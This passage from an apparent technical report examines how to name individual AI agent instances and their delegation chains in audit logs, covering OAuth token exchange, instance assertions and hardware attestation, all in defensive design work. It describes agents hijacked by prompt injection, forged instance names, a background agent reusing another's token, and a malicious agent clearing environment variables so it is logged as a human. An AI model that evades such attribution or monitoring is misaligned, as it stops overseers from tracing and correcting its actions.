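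Kasselman and colleagues want the issuer to assess the agent and its environment whenever it issues or renews a credential, using evidence such as software integrity, configuration or where the program is running. With renewal every half-hour, a valid certificate could help investigators by showing that the program had passed those checks fairly recently. But as Otsuka and colleagues put it, such credentials authenticate the container and not the content. A check on planner-agent's image would not detect that a web page had changed the model's goal.

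Kasselman works for Defakto, which sells a SPIFFE-based platform. He has reported a consensus at a November 2025 industry event that agents are workloads with special authorization needs. He also warned that SPIRE takes years of experience to master and recommended his employer's product. He therefore has a commercial interest, though his co-authors on the draft include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

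*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes something similar as the most likely near-term pattern inside companies. An agent would have a service account with extra fields for its model, provider and version, perhaps issued through SPIFFE. Those fields would help an investigator who suspects a faulty release, but they would not distinguish the ten replicas, which would normally share all three values.

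### What Block has deployed

Otsuka and colleagues write that the payments company Block has deployed "the full SPIFFE+WIMSE+OAuth stack in production", and they consider it one of the first real-world validations of the approach. Their source is a talk that Brett Caley, a security engineer at Block, gave at the November 2025 event, as reported in GitGuardian's *Workload Identity Day Zero Atlanta*.

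GitGuardian's report supports only part of that claim. It describes how Caley's team moved from unencrypted keys in code repositories to SPIRE and "x509 everywhere". It does not mention Block deploying WIMSE or OAuth, though both appear in the title it gives for Caley's talk, "WIMSE, OAUTH and SPIFFE: A Standards-Based Blueprint for Securing Workloads at Scale".

The organiser's agenda, CyberArk's *Workload Identity Day Zero* (2025), lists that title for a different talk, by Kasselman and Joe Salowey of CyberArk. Caley's talk was "Datacenter, Cloud, AI, Who Am I?", and its abstract describes a SPIFFE and SPIRE platform that covers Block's own data centres, several clouds and "emerging AI environments". Block was still preparing for AI workloads that authenticate and make decisions on their own. The claim about the full stack probably came from the wrong title.

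Block has a long record with SPIRE. Its subsidiary Square described one use in *AWS OIDC Authentication with SPIFFE* in August 2021. Developers had been pasting AWS keys into files by hand, and some keys had gone unchanged for years. Under the new system, a program in Square's data centre obtains a JWT-SVID from SPIRE and exchanges it for short-lived AWS credentials using OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. At the time, Square had made the system generally available and was moving its applications to it.

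Square set each token's audience to a single AWS account, so a stolen token would not work on the application's other accounts. Square acknowledged that a thief could still use any role on that account that the application was allowed to use. It accepted this risk because a separate audience for every role would have required constant updates and run into an AWS limit of 100 audiences. Each token contained the application's name, so AWS could tell which application was calling but not which copy of it.

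Block's experience is therefore good evidence that a large company can run SPIRE for years across data centres and clouds, but it does not yet show that anyone has used the full set of standards to tell one running AI agent from another.

### Names that cross company borders

South objects mainly that SPIFFE depends on knowledge and control of the infrastructure where a program runs. An agent that works across companies has to identify itself to services whose owners cannot see the machines it runs on. South concludes that today's methods work well for one agent using many tools inside one organisation, but that such identities do not naturally extend beyond it.

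SPIFFE's defenders can answer that its names work outside the organisation that issues them. AWS could not see into Square's data centre, yet it accepted Square's tokens, because Square published the public keys of its SPIRE servers and AWS checked the signatures against them. Two companies can accept tokens from each other's agents in the same way. At the November 2025 event, two AWS employees presented SPIFFE as a way to identify agents across clouds and trust domains.

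But Square used those tokens to reach its own AWS accounts. If its selectors were too broad or an intruder had taken over one of its machines, Square's own data was at risk, so it had a strong reason to check its programs carefully. When planner-agent calls the enterprise's records service, the vendor checks the program, but the enterprise bears most of the risk. The enterprise can verify that the vendor's SPIRE server signed the name, but it cannot see the registration entry, the machine or the process behind it.

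## Naming the agent instance and its delegation chain

A SPIFFE name may not reach the service that writes the log. When `planner-agent` uses an SVID to authenticate to the authorization server, the server checks the SPIFFE ID but issues a token without it, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*. The records service receives only the name `planner-agent`, however precisely SPIRE identified the caller. The log can name a single running agent only if the token includes that instance's name.

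### Acting as Alice or for Alice

OAuth already has a way to name an acting party. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Alice has a token that identifies only her, so the service cannot tell the agent from Alice. An agent with delegated authority has a token that names both Alice and the agent.

The standard lets a program trade one token for another. An agent would use it like this:

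1. Planner-agent sends the authorization server a token that represents Alice, called the `subject_token`.
2. It can also send an `actor_token`, which represents planner-agent itself.
3. The server checks what it has received and issues a new token for the records service.

Without an actor token, the result can only be impersonation. With one, the server can add a claim called `act`, for actor:

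```
{
  "iss": "https://login.enterprise.example",
  "aud": "https://records.enterprise.example",
  "sub": "alice@enterprise.example",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "exp": 1773070200,
  "act": { "sub": "planner-agent" }
}
```

A service that logs both the agent's name and the user's can record "planner-agent, for Alice". The token in the 14:32 incident had no `act` claim, but its `client_id` showed which application had requested it. If the service had logged only `sub`, the entry would have implied that Alice exported the records herself.

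When one agent hands work to another, the server can nest the claims. Suppose planner-agent passes a search to search-agent, which exchanges the token again:

```
"sub": "alice@enterprise.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "search-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "planner-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor, search-agent, is the one acting now. The innermost is the earliest, so the chain runs from Alice to planner-agent to search-agent.

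### What the standard leaves open

A chain like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because RFC 8693 leaves a lot to whoever runs the authorization server:

- The server may issue a token without an `act` claim even if the client supplied an actor token.
- It may accept exchanges from clients that have not authenticated. Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others.
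- The new token has no lasting link to the old one. If the enterprise revokes Alice's original token, the tokens derived from it may keep working.
- The standard sets no rules for who must trust whom, or for how the server should verify an actor.

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", and the service must not use them in that decision.

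The authorization server signs the whole token, and the agents in the chain do not sign their own entries, so the records service relies on that server to have copied the earlier names correctly. If an exchange dropped a name, the remaining chain would look complete. An IETF draft on actor chains similarly criticizes token exchange for not defining how to preserve and validate a delegation path over several exchanges.

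RFC 8693 defines an optional claim, `may_act`, that identifies the party allowed to act for a token's subject. The authorization server can check this claim before exchanging the token. If the claim in Alice's token named planner-agent, the server could refuse an exchange requested by another program that had obtained the token.

### Why not register every instance?

In the tokens above, `planner-agent` is still the name of a product, and all its copies share one registration. People noticed this problem long before AI agents. *OAuth Client Instance Extension* (Richer, 2010) proposed two extra parameters to describe the client instance when a program asked for a user's approval.

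One alternative is to register each instance as a separate client with its own identifier and a locally stored secret. The security consultant Derek Atkins preferred this approach in the mailing-list thread *Client Instances of An Application*.

In *OAuth registers clients. Agent platforms run instances*, McGuinness estimates that if 1,000 agents each start five sub-agents a day, registering each sub-agent would require 1,000 × 5 × 365 registrations a year, or about 1.8 million. He argues that the registry would start to resemble a stream of measurements more than a list of applications that administrators have decided to trust.

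The number works out to one registration every 17 seconds, which an ordinary database can handle, so it is not a strong objection by itself. But the busier vendor in the SPIRE example, with 5,000 ten-minute sessions open at a time, would make about 263 million registrations a year.

The stronger objections to registering each copy as a separate client concern what a registration is for. Alice approved planner-agent. If each copy were a separate client, she would have to approve every one, or the server would need a rule for extending her approval to new copies. An administrator who wanted to limit planner-agent would face thousands of identifiers not linked to the product. Some servers also let any program register without authenticating, so a new identifier on those servers would not show that the program was a genuine copy of planner-agent.

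### Client instance assertions

McGuinness's proposal keeps the single registration and adds a signed statement about the copy, called a client instance assertion. In the incident, it would work roughly like this:

1. The vendor adds a list called `instance_issuers` to planner-agent's registration. It names the attesters that may vouch for planner-agent's copies.
2. At 14:25 the platform starts a copy, planner-7f3c, which has its own key pair.
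3. An attester authenticates the copy and signs an assertion that contains the copy's name, the client identifier and the thumbprint of the copy's key.
4. The copy sends the authorization server the grant that represents Alice's approval, planner-agent's usual client credential, the assertion and a DPoP proof signed with its own key.
5. The server checks that the registration lists this attester, that the signature is valid, that the assertion is for planner-agent, that nobody has used it before and that its key matches the DPoP proof.
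6. The server issues a token with Alice in `sub`, the copy in `act` and the key's thumbprint in `cnf`.

The records service then checks the DPoP proof sent with each request, as it would for any token bound to a key. The draft also supports mutual TLS. If an agent acts for itself rather than for a user, its name goes in `sub` and the token has no `act` claim.

The check on the client identifier matters when one attester serves several products. Without it, a copy of another product could present its own assertion and appear in the log as a copy of planner-agent.

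Vendors that already use SPIFFE can have an attester turn an SVID into an assertion, but the conversion does not make the name more precise. If ten replicas share one SPIFFE ID, the attester needs another way to tell them apart before it can give each its own name.

### The agent instance profile

The assertion draft covers any kind of software. McGuinness's agent instance profile, a companion draft, adds four claims for AI agents:

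| Claim | Content | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_instance_id` (required) | The name of one running agent | The service, as the actor's name |
| `agent_platform` | The software that runs the agent, such as an orchestrator and its version | The authorization server, which may pass it on |
| `agent_model` | The main model configured for the agent, and optionally its version | The authorization server, which may pass it on |
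| `agent_runtime` | Evidence about the environment, for instance from protected hardware | The authorization server only |

For planner-7f3c, the decoded assertion might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.vendor.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://vendor.example/ns/planner/instance/planner-7f3c",
  "aud": "https://login.enterprise.example",
  "client_id": "planner-agent",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
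  "agent_instance_id":
    "spiffe://vendor.example/ns/planner/instance/planner-7f3c",
  "iat": 1773066300,
  "exp": 1773066600,
  "jti": "c47e19d0",
  "agent_platform": "https://vendor.example/orchestrator-5",
  "agent_model": {
    "id": "https://vendor.example/models/planner",
    "version": "3.1"
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "NzbLsXh8..." }
}
```

The attester chooses the `agent_instance_id`. The attester is usually the platform's control plane, the software that starts, supervises and stops the agents. The ID must be unique among all the instances the attester vouches for, including those of other clients, and must stay the same for as long as the instance lasts.

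The attester must not derive the name from a key, because a change of key would make one agent look like two in the log. If the platform moves planner-7f3c to another machine halfway through a task and gives it a new key, the records service can keep applying the same limits and blocks under the same name. But refresh tokens stay tied to the old key, so the agent has to obtain new tokens another way.

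The model claim could help an investigator who suspects a faulty model release, but it can be out of date. If the platform replaced the model at 14:40, a token issued at 14:30 would still name the old one until 15:30. The old name would last even longer if the authorization server issued a refreshed token from the details it stored at the start. For services that need current information, McGuinness recommends short-lived assertions, with a fresh one at each refresh.

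Once the vendor has registered planner-agent for the profile, the server has to reject most token requests without evidence about the instance. Otherwise a compromised copy could leave out the assertion, receive an ordinary token and again be indistinguishable from the other copies. Refreshes are an exception because they can rely on stored details, and the server can also exempt certain kinds of request that come from the control plane rather than an agent. A token issued under a control-plane exemption doesn't identify an instance, so these exemptions are worth checking if a log entry has no `act` claim.

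A client attestation can also carry the same four claims. *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines it as a way for a client instance to prove that it is genuine without telling the attester which service it wants to use. The draft authenticates the instance to the authorization server but does not define how later tokens should name it; the agent profile does. The vendor's registration lists the acceptable attesters for an instance assertion, whereas the authorization server decides which attesters to trust for a client attestation. A server that trusted the wrong attester could therefore accept false copies of planner-agent even if the vendor had not endorsed any attester.

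### Sub-agents

A sub-agent that needs its own token has to present its own evidence. Suppose planner-7f3c hands a search to a helper, search-sub-92ae, at 14:30. The helper has its own key and its own assertion. It sends the authorization server the parent's token as the `subject_token` and its assertion as the `actor_token`, and receives something like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.enterprise.example",
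  "aud": "https://records.enterprise.example",
  "sub": "alice@enterprise.example",
  "client_id": "planner-agent",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "iat": 1773066600,
  "exp": 1773070200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "9aBQfFxY..." },
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://issuer.vendor.example",
    "sub": "spiffe://vendor.example/ns/planner/instance/search-sub-92ae",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance",
    "cnf": { "jkt": "9aBQfFxY..." },
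    "act": {
      "iss": "https://issuer.vendor.example",
      "sub": "spiffe://vendor.example/ns/planner/instance/planner-7f3c",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance"
    }
  }
}
```

The `cnf` claim at the top now contains the helper's key, so the parent cannot use this token. The server can also narrow the permissions at this point. It may add an agent instance to the chain only if that instance has presented evidence. This is a clear improvement on RFC 8693, which puts almost no limits on the basis for an actor's name.

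McGuinness writes that a compromised agent cannot shed its identity by starting sub-agents, because its name stays in every descendant's token. This is true of sub-agents that obtain their tokens by exchange. If a sub-agent instead asks its parent to make the request, the token names only the parent. If the platform gives the sub-agent a separate authorization from Alice, the sub-agent's token does not name the parent.

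The chain also records whose token the helper exchanged, but that may not be who started the helper. If a background agent on the same platform found planner-7f3c's token in a cache and exchanged it using its own valid assertion, the resulting token would look just like a legitimate helper's. The profile lets the authorization server decide which instances may make such exchanges, so how reliably the chain shows who started a helper depends on how strict that policy is.

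Delegation chains are even weaker when they cross from one platform or authorization server to another. The server that adds a name is responsible for checking the evidence for it, and later servers have to rely on that server. The profile sets no extra rules for these cases.

### Transaction tokens

After the records service accepts a request, it may call other programs to carry it out, such as a database, an export program and a storage system. If those calls use only the records service's own identity, neither Alice nor her agent will appear in those programs' logs.

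Transaction tokens, another OAuth proposal, are meant to carry this context through a company's internal systems. A token service inside the company issues a signed token for the request, and each program passes it along unchanged. According to IETF (2024) minutes, each trust domain has one logical token service, which also decides whether the client may carry out the transaction. McGuinness suggests deriving transaction tokens from access tokens that name the agent instance. The storage system's log could then name search-sub-92ae as well.

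For this to work, the different kinds of token have to describe actors in the same way. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards do not define a consistent way to do so, and proposes one.

### The 14:32 incident with named instances

In McGuinness's replay of the incident, search-sub-92ae is the culprit. The enterprise's log would answer some of the original questions but not all of them:

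| Question | Original log | Log with the actor chain |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy made the call? | Any of thousands | search-sub-92ae, if the attester named it correctly |
| Was it serving a session Alice had started, or using a stored credential? | Unknown | Still unclear without the vendor's session records |
| Had another agent started it? | Unknown | It exchanged a token that belonged to planner-7f3c |
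| Does the compromise reach other customers? | Unknown | Still unknown, but the vendor knows which two instances to examine first |
| Can anyone stop it without disabling planner-agent? | Only through a slow, coordinated change of credentials | Yes, though existing tokens may work until they expire |

McGuinness's log also records that the parent started the helper at 14:25 and the issuer attested it at 14:30. The tokens in his examples don't include these times. RFC 8693 excludes expiry times and other non-identity claims from `act`, so investigators would probably have to get the times from the attester or the authorization server.

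The platform can shut down the named instance, the attester can refuse it new assertions, and the authorization server can refuse it new tokens. None of these steps cancels a JWT that the records service checks by itself, so search-sub-92ae's token would still work until 15:30. But the records service can now block that one name immediately, because the name is in the token.

Blocking the parent is harder. If the records service blocked planner-7f3c, it would still accept the helpers' tokens, since the standard forbids it from refusing a request because of an earlier actor. To stop the helpers, it would have to search its log for every helper that had planner-7f3c in its chain and block each one. Meanwhile, the authorization server could refuse to exchange any more of the parent's tokens.

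McGuinness recommends leaving the parent running and revoking only the helper. That seems too optimistic at the start of an investigation, when a hidden instruction might have reached the helper through the parent. An enterprise that has the delegation chain can stop both without disrupting the vendor's other customers.

In this incident, revocation would come too late to save the records, because the monitoring system detected the export hours afterwards, when the token had already expired. The main gain is that investigators would know where to look and planner-agent could keep working for everybody else.

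Services could also use the names to prevent problems. In an example from the agent profile, a service that fronts a project tracker limits the number of requests from each instance, so that one runaway session does not slow down the others. The service can also require human confirmation before an agent does something destructive, and it can limit agents that run older models to read-only access.

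### When the platform vouches for itself

All of this depends on the attester, which is usually the vendor. McGuinness distinguishes three arrangements. In platform self-attestation, the platform's control plane attests to the platform's own agents. In hardware-rooted attestation, the attester also has evidence from the machine the agent runs on. In independent attestation, someone other than the platform's operator attests to the agents, such as an enterprise that runs its agents on a rented platform.

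Self-attestation works reasonably well against a rogue agent. If a hidden instruction takes over search-sub-92ae, the agent still can't change its own name, as long as the control plane is separate and the agent can't reach the attester's signing key. Most incidents that worry security teams probably start with one compromised copy on an otherwise honest platform.

Naming the instance does not work against a compromised platform. Suppose an intruder steals the attester's signing key and has also obtained planner-agent's client credentials and a grant from Alice. The intruder makes a new key pair and uses the stolen key to sign an assertion that ties the pair to the name of an innocent copy of the agent, say planner-2c41. Every check at the authorization server and the records service passes. The intruder's requests are then logged under planner-2c41, which was doing unrelated work at the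 time. If the enterprise blocks planner-2c41, the intruder can sign a new assertion with another name.

In that case the new log is worse than the old one in one respect. Investigators knew that the old entry left thousands of candidates, but the new entry identifies only one copy, the wrong one. They might discover the error if the vendor keeps a separate record of which key it gave to each copy, but an intruder with that much access may be able to alter that record too.

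A thief with this vendor's key could not invent copies of another company's agent, because an attester can vouch only for copies of clients that list it. The vendor can remove the attester from its registration, but a server with a cached copy of the registration may accept the attester for a while longer, and removing it does not by itself cancel tokens the server has already issued.

Even without an intruder, a dishonest vendor could misname its agents, perhaps to make a fault in the whole product look like the failure of one copy. The scheme helps a little here, because the vendor has to choose a name before the request and the enterprise keeps that name in its own log. If the vendor instead names a container by email after the export, it can wait until it knows what went wrong and who is asking. With a signed name in the log, the vendor would have to keep its later account consistent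 with what it said at 14:30.

But the vendor still controls what the name refers to. Although the enterprise can read `search-sub-92ae` in its log, only the vendor can say what that helper was doing, for whom, and whether it is still running.

Independent attestation would change that, but it is hard to arrange for a hosted product. An enterprise can vouch for agents that run in its own cloud account, where it can see them start, but it cannot see inside the vendor's data centre. The profile forbids vendors to present self-attestation as anything stronger, yet it defines no standard claim for the type of attestation. McGuinness explains that the type is a judgement by the authorization server, and a claim would make it look like an attested fact. That is a fair reason, but without the claim, someone reading the log may have to ask the server's operator how far to trust a name.

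Registration is another weakness, because some clients are identified by a web address where they publish their own registration details, including their list of attesters. An unknown agent could list an attester that it runs itself and give its copies any names. McGuinness advises that an authorization server check attesters listed this way against the server's own policy, such as a list of recognised platforms, before accepting them.

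### Where the proposals stand

Token exchange is the only part of this that is a standard so far. The agent instance profile is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. Its only version dates from 4 July 2026 and expires on 5 January 2027.

The assertion draft that the agent profile refers to has changed quickly. McGuinness (2026) published the first version in May as *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens*, which reused the `actor_token` parameter for every kind of token request. The June version gave the assertion its own parameter for everything except token exchange. The IETF now lists the draft as replaced by a successor on client instance identifiers, so the agent profile's reference is out of date, and anyone who built the scheme today would probably have to change it.

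Other groups are working on overlapping problems:

- The draft on actor chains offers six ways to record a delegation path. Three rely on declared chains and three on verified ones, and they differ in how much of the path each party can see.
- Okutomi (2026), in *Session-Bound Agent Identity*, combines TLS, attestation, OAuth and signed requests to tie an agent's identity to a session.
- Kasselman and colleagues prefer to apply existing standards, as with their treatment of agents as workloads.
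- Looker and colleagues' draft on client attestation has the firmest standing, since the OAuth working group has adopted it. It stops short of naming the instance to the service.

The number of drafts has become a problem. At an OAuth meeting on AI agents in June, George Fletcher asked how the group should choose which drafts to take up and said there was too much for one person to read, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). The group held further online meetings in September and planned more for October. Flanagan (2026), a consultant on identity standards, cautioned in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that putting a proposal on the agenda did not mean the group had accepted it.

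According to IETF notes of the WIMSE working group's July meeting, the group's architecture draft now distinguishes a workload from a workload instance, which matches the distinction between a product and a running copy. The draft also covers delegation and impersonation.

In November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that they discussed the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers. She concedes that people in the field have not always been precise about whether they mean a piece of software or one instance of it. Her example is an agent that creates a sub-agent, which raises the question of what the service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know.

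Flanagan doubts that every service needs to know the agent instance and its delegation chain. A service can establish that an agent has permission to book a room without learning which instance is asking or who sent it. She is probably right about access control. But nobody knows at the time of a request whether an investigator will later need those names, and any name the authorization server leaves out of the token will be missing from the log.

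## Hardware attestation: what a chip can vouch for

When the vendor's control plane names its own agents, the enterprise has to trust the vendor's account of what ran in the vendor's data centre. A chip in the vendor's machine can also sign statements, using a key that the vendor did not choose. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025) explains that users and operators set up the keys for logging in to services, while manufacturers configure attestation keys in particular devices. The enterprise could then rely on Intel or AMD instead of the vendor, at least for what the chip can measure.

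### Protecting a key and reporting code

Security hardware can hold a private key so that nobody can copy it, and it can report which code a machine has loaded. People often confuse these two services.

Some hardware can hold a key and sign data with it. Apple's Secure Enclave is a protected part of its processors. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most PCs and many servers, and a hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device in which companies keep their most valuable keys. With each of these, a program sends in data and gets back a signature, and the key never leaves the hardware. Keeping planner-agent's key K in such hardware would rule out forgotten copies, but, as with any keystore, it would not stop other programs from asking for signatures.

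A report on code starts with a measurement, which is a hash of the code. In measured boot, permanent code in the machine hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes such a chain and notes that it could continue to applications. It also points out that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Other components must supply them, so the TPM's signature on a measurement is only as reliable as the software that took the measurement.

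A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory that the operating system and the machine's operator cannot normally read. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a real one with others). According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX. Agents that run in TEEs will therefore mostly run in protected virtual machines.

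| Hardware | Stops people copying a key | Reports what code is running |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Enclave | Yes | Not by itself |
| HSM | Yes | Usually not, and it may serve many programs |
| TPM | Yes | Signs measurements that other components supply |
| TEE | Yes, if the code inside keeps the key there | Yes, for the code present at the start |

### Who does what in remote attestation

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of what it is running. If the vendor ran planner-7f3c in a protected virtual machine, the roles that Birkholz and colleagues define would work like this:

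1. The virtual machine and its processor are the attester. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version and some data from the program inside. This report is the evidence.
2. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It then compares the measurement with its reference values, the hashes of software it accepts.
3. The verifier signs an attestation result, for instance "approved build of planner-agent, current firmware".
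4. The relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. Here that would be the authorization server, which could receive the result in the `agent_runtime` claim of McGuinness's profile.

The attester can collect the result and show it to many relying parties, as a traveller does with a passport. Alternatively, it can send its evidence to the relying party, which asks the verifier about it, as an employer might check an applicant's references. Investigators need somebody to keep the evidence, because the result shows only that the evidence met the verifier's policy at the time. The evidence is unlikely to be in the records service's log, because McGuinness forbids the authorization server to pass it on verbatim and suggests passing on a rough grade of assurance instead.

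One company can fill several of these roles. If the vendor runs the verifier, the enterprise must still take the vendor's word. Even if the verifier is independent, the reference values may come from the vendor. A match then shows only that the machine loaded a build the vendor had approved, and that build could be bad. The enterprise gains more assurance if someone else has reviewed the source code and can reproduce the hash from it.

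A matching measurement also does not identify an instance, because ten replicas of planner-agent started from the same image all have the same measurement. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. To tell the replicas apart, the verifier needs something that differs between them, such as the processor's serial number or a key.

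### How old the evidence is

An attacker could save a good report and present it after changing the software, so the verifier has to check that the report is recent. The attester can include a signed time, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. The verifier can instead send a nonce, which the attester must include in the signed report. Alternatively, a separate service can periodically broadcast a new value, and verifiers accept reports that contain a recent one.

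A nonce dates the signature but not the measurement. Suppose the virtual machine starts at 09:00:00, when the processor measures it. The verifier sends a nonce at 14:25:00, the processor signs the report at 14:25:01, and the verifier checks it at 14:25:02. Birkholz and colleagues' rules give two ages:

```
signature:    14:25:02 - 14:25:00                  = at most 2 s
measurement:  2 s + (14:25:01 - 09:00:00)          = at most 5 h 25 min 3 s
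```

The verifier can calculate the age of the measurement only if it trusts the attester to report how long ago the measurement was made. In this example the evidence is two seconds old, but it describes what the machine loaded early in the morning. It does not record anything planner-7f3c read or downloaded later that morning.

### Tying a session key to the evidence

So far the evidence is about a machine, while the log entry at 14:32 is about a request. A key can connect them:

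1. The harness generates K inside the protected virtual machine.
2. It asks the processor for a report and supplies a hash of K's public key and the verifier's nonce. Intel's and AMD's reports have 64 bytes of space for this.
3. The authorization server gets the attestation result and puts K's fingerprint in the token's `cnf` claim.
4. The harness signs its requests with K, as in DPoP.

The processor does not check what the 64 bytes mean. If a faulty harness wrote K to an ordinary disk, or asked for a report on an outsider's public key, the report would look just as valid. Investigators can conclude that K stayed inside only if they know that code with this measurement keeps its keys inside, so they again depend on whoever reviewed the code.

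Protocol designers can also easily tie the evidence to the wrong thing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and with each one a client could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data to a malicious machine. Affected products included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. According to SC Media, the protocol concentrates on the integrity of the software and not on where the server is. This protocol, designed by attestation specialists, again confuses a product with a running copy.

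### The Entity Attestation Token

Manufacturers have their own report formats. Lundblade and colleagues' standard, RFC 9711, defines a common one, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which is a JWT or a more compact binary equivalent. Their simplest example describes a small connected device:

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "MIDBNH28iioisjPy",
  "ueid": "AgAEizrK3Q",
  "oemid": 76543,
  "swname": "Acme IoT OS",
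  "swversion": "3.1.4"
}
```

The `ueid` is in effect the device's serial number, and `oemid` identifies its manufacturer. Other optional claims can contain measurements, the device's uptime, and whether debugging is enabled. Debugging can let an outsider look inside a running program. The `bootseed` claim changes each time the device starts. If the vendor gave every agent its own virtual machine, `bootseed` could help distinguish two agents that had run on the same hardware.

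The EAT standard sets no minimum level of security, and Lundblade and colleagues acknowledge that some implementations may rely on simple software defences, so an EAT is not necessarily evidence from hardware. The standard also does not specify what a verifier must check. A verifier can copy a claim from the evidence into its result without testing it, so someone who finds `"swversion": "3.1.4"` in a result has to read the verifier's policy to learn whether the verifier confirmed it.

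### An agent on an engineer's Mac

On 1 December 2026, the AWS specialist Aidan Steele published *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026), a demonstration that combines some of these elements. Steele wanted an AWS account's log to distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an AI agent on the same engineer's laptop. Both normally use the engineer's credentials, so an entry about a deleted storage bucket would name the engineer even if the agent deleted it.

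Steele's design works roughly as follows:

1. The engineer or an agent runs an AWS command, which calls Steele's credential program.
2. The program reads its environment variables, the settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Coding agents leave their names there. Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` and Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`.
3. The program connects to Steele's login server over mutual TLS, with a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave.
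4. The server issues a token that names the engineer, the agent and the agent's session.
5. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials and, through a new feature called enhanced trusted identity propagation, copies the extra claims into its log.

Steele's example of a log entry includes these lines, with the serial number shortened:

```
"transactionContext": {
  "IdentityProvider": {
    "agent": "amp",
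    "agent_session": "T-01a23088-452b-732d-aa36-8e4103be2f0d",
    "device_serial": "J67W...",
    "agent_evidence": "env"
  }
}
```

This is more than the records service had at 14:32. An investigator can trace the entry to one conversation with one agent on one laptop.

An agent on the laptop could try to replace the credential program with a version that always reports a human. Apple's App Attest is meant to prevent this. According to Apple's *DCAppAttestService*, an app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app, and the app then uses the key to sign its messages to the server. App Attest came to the Mac only this year, with macOS 27. Steele argues that a server can now trust a laptop's answer about agents even if it does not fully trust the laptop.

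The server can trust that the right program gave the answer, but the program may have been fooled. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and explains how a malicious agent could get around it, by starting the program with a clean set of variables and hiding which process had started it. The links in the chain have very different support:

| Link | What supports it | Hardware-backed? |
|---|---|---|
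| The credential request used a key on one particular Mac | The Secure Enclave, which does not release the key | Yes |
| The unmodified credential program used that key | App Attest and the program's code signature | Partly, because Apple and macOS connect the key to the program |
| Amp started the program | Environment variables | No |
| Amp was working in session `T-01a23088...` | Environment variables | No |
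| Amp sent the logged request | Possession of the temporary credentials | No |

The chip's attestation therefore covers the key and, with Apple's help, the credential program, but not the presence of an agent. The entry can also be wrong, since a person could set `AMP_THREAD_ID` by hand or an agent could use another session's number. An entry without an agent's name is particularly weak evidence that a human acted.

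Steele suggests that companies could write access rules that let an engineer read certain files but refuse an agent acting for the same engineer. Such a rule would stop only an agent that identifies itself, so it would mainly prevent accidents. Steele says the design is more for improving operations than for locking things down. The value `"env"` in the log is useful for that, because it shows a later reader how the program knew about the agent. The code is a demonstration written by an AI, and Steele has not reviewed it closely.

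Apple warns that App Attest cannot definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system. Replying to Lou in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, an Apple engineer described someone setting up a device to produce attestations from a genuine app and pass them to fake copies elsewhere. The fake copies cannot sign with the genuine device's key, but they can presumably keep requesting signatures from that device. To help developers spot such a device, Apple provides an approximate count of the keys that a device has had certified in the past 30 days, according to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026).

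Most agents could not use App Attest today. In the forum thread *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27*, an Apple engineer explains that on the Mac it works only in full apps that a user is running, not in background services. On Apple's *App Attest* forum page, a developer reports that keys stop working after a restart on macOS 27.2.1.

### What a measurement leaves out

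Suppose the vendor runs planner-agent's harness in a protected virtual machine, and the harness calls a language model over the internet. The measurement covers only the harness, because the model runs on another company's computers. If that company replaced the model, the harness's report would not change. The model's host could attest its own machines, and the harness could refuse to call a host that failed the check. The enterprise would then have evidence of which model had answered, but no evidence of what the answer was.

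Agents also change what they run. If the harness lets the model use a command line, planner-7f3c can download and run a script at 13:00 that the 09:00 measurement doesn't cover. An operating system can keep measuring programs as they start, but a verifier is unlikely to have a reference value for a script the model wrote a minute earlier.

The hash also doesn't cover Alice's request or the web pages that planner-agent reads. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, notes that attestation establishes what code a machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. Attestation leaves even more unverified for an agent, because a correct harness in an intact TEE will still sign a request that came from a prompt injection, and its attestation report will be accurate.

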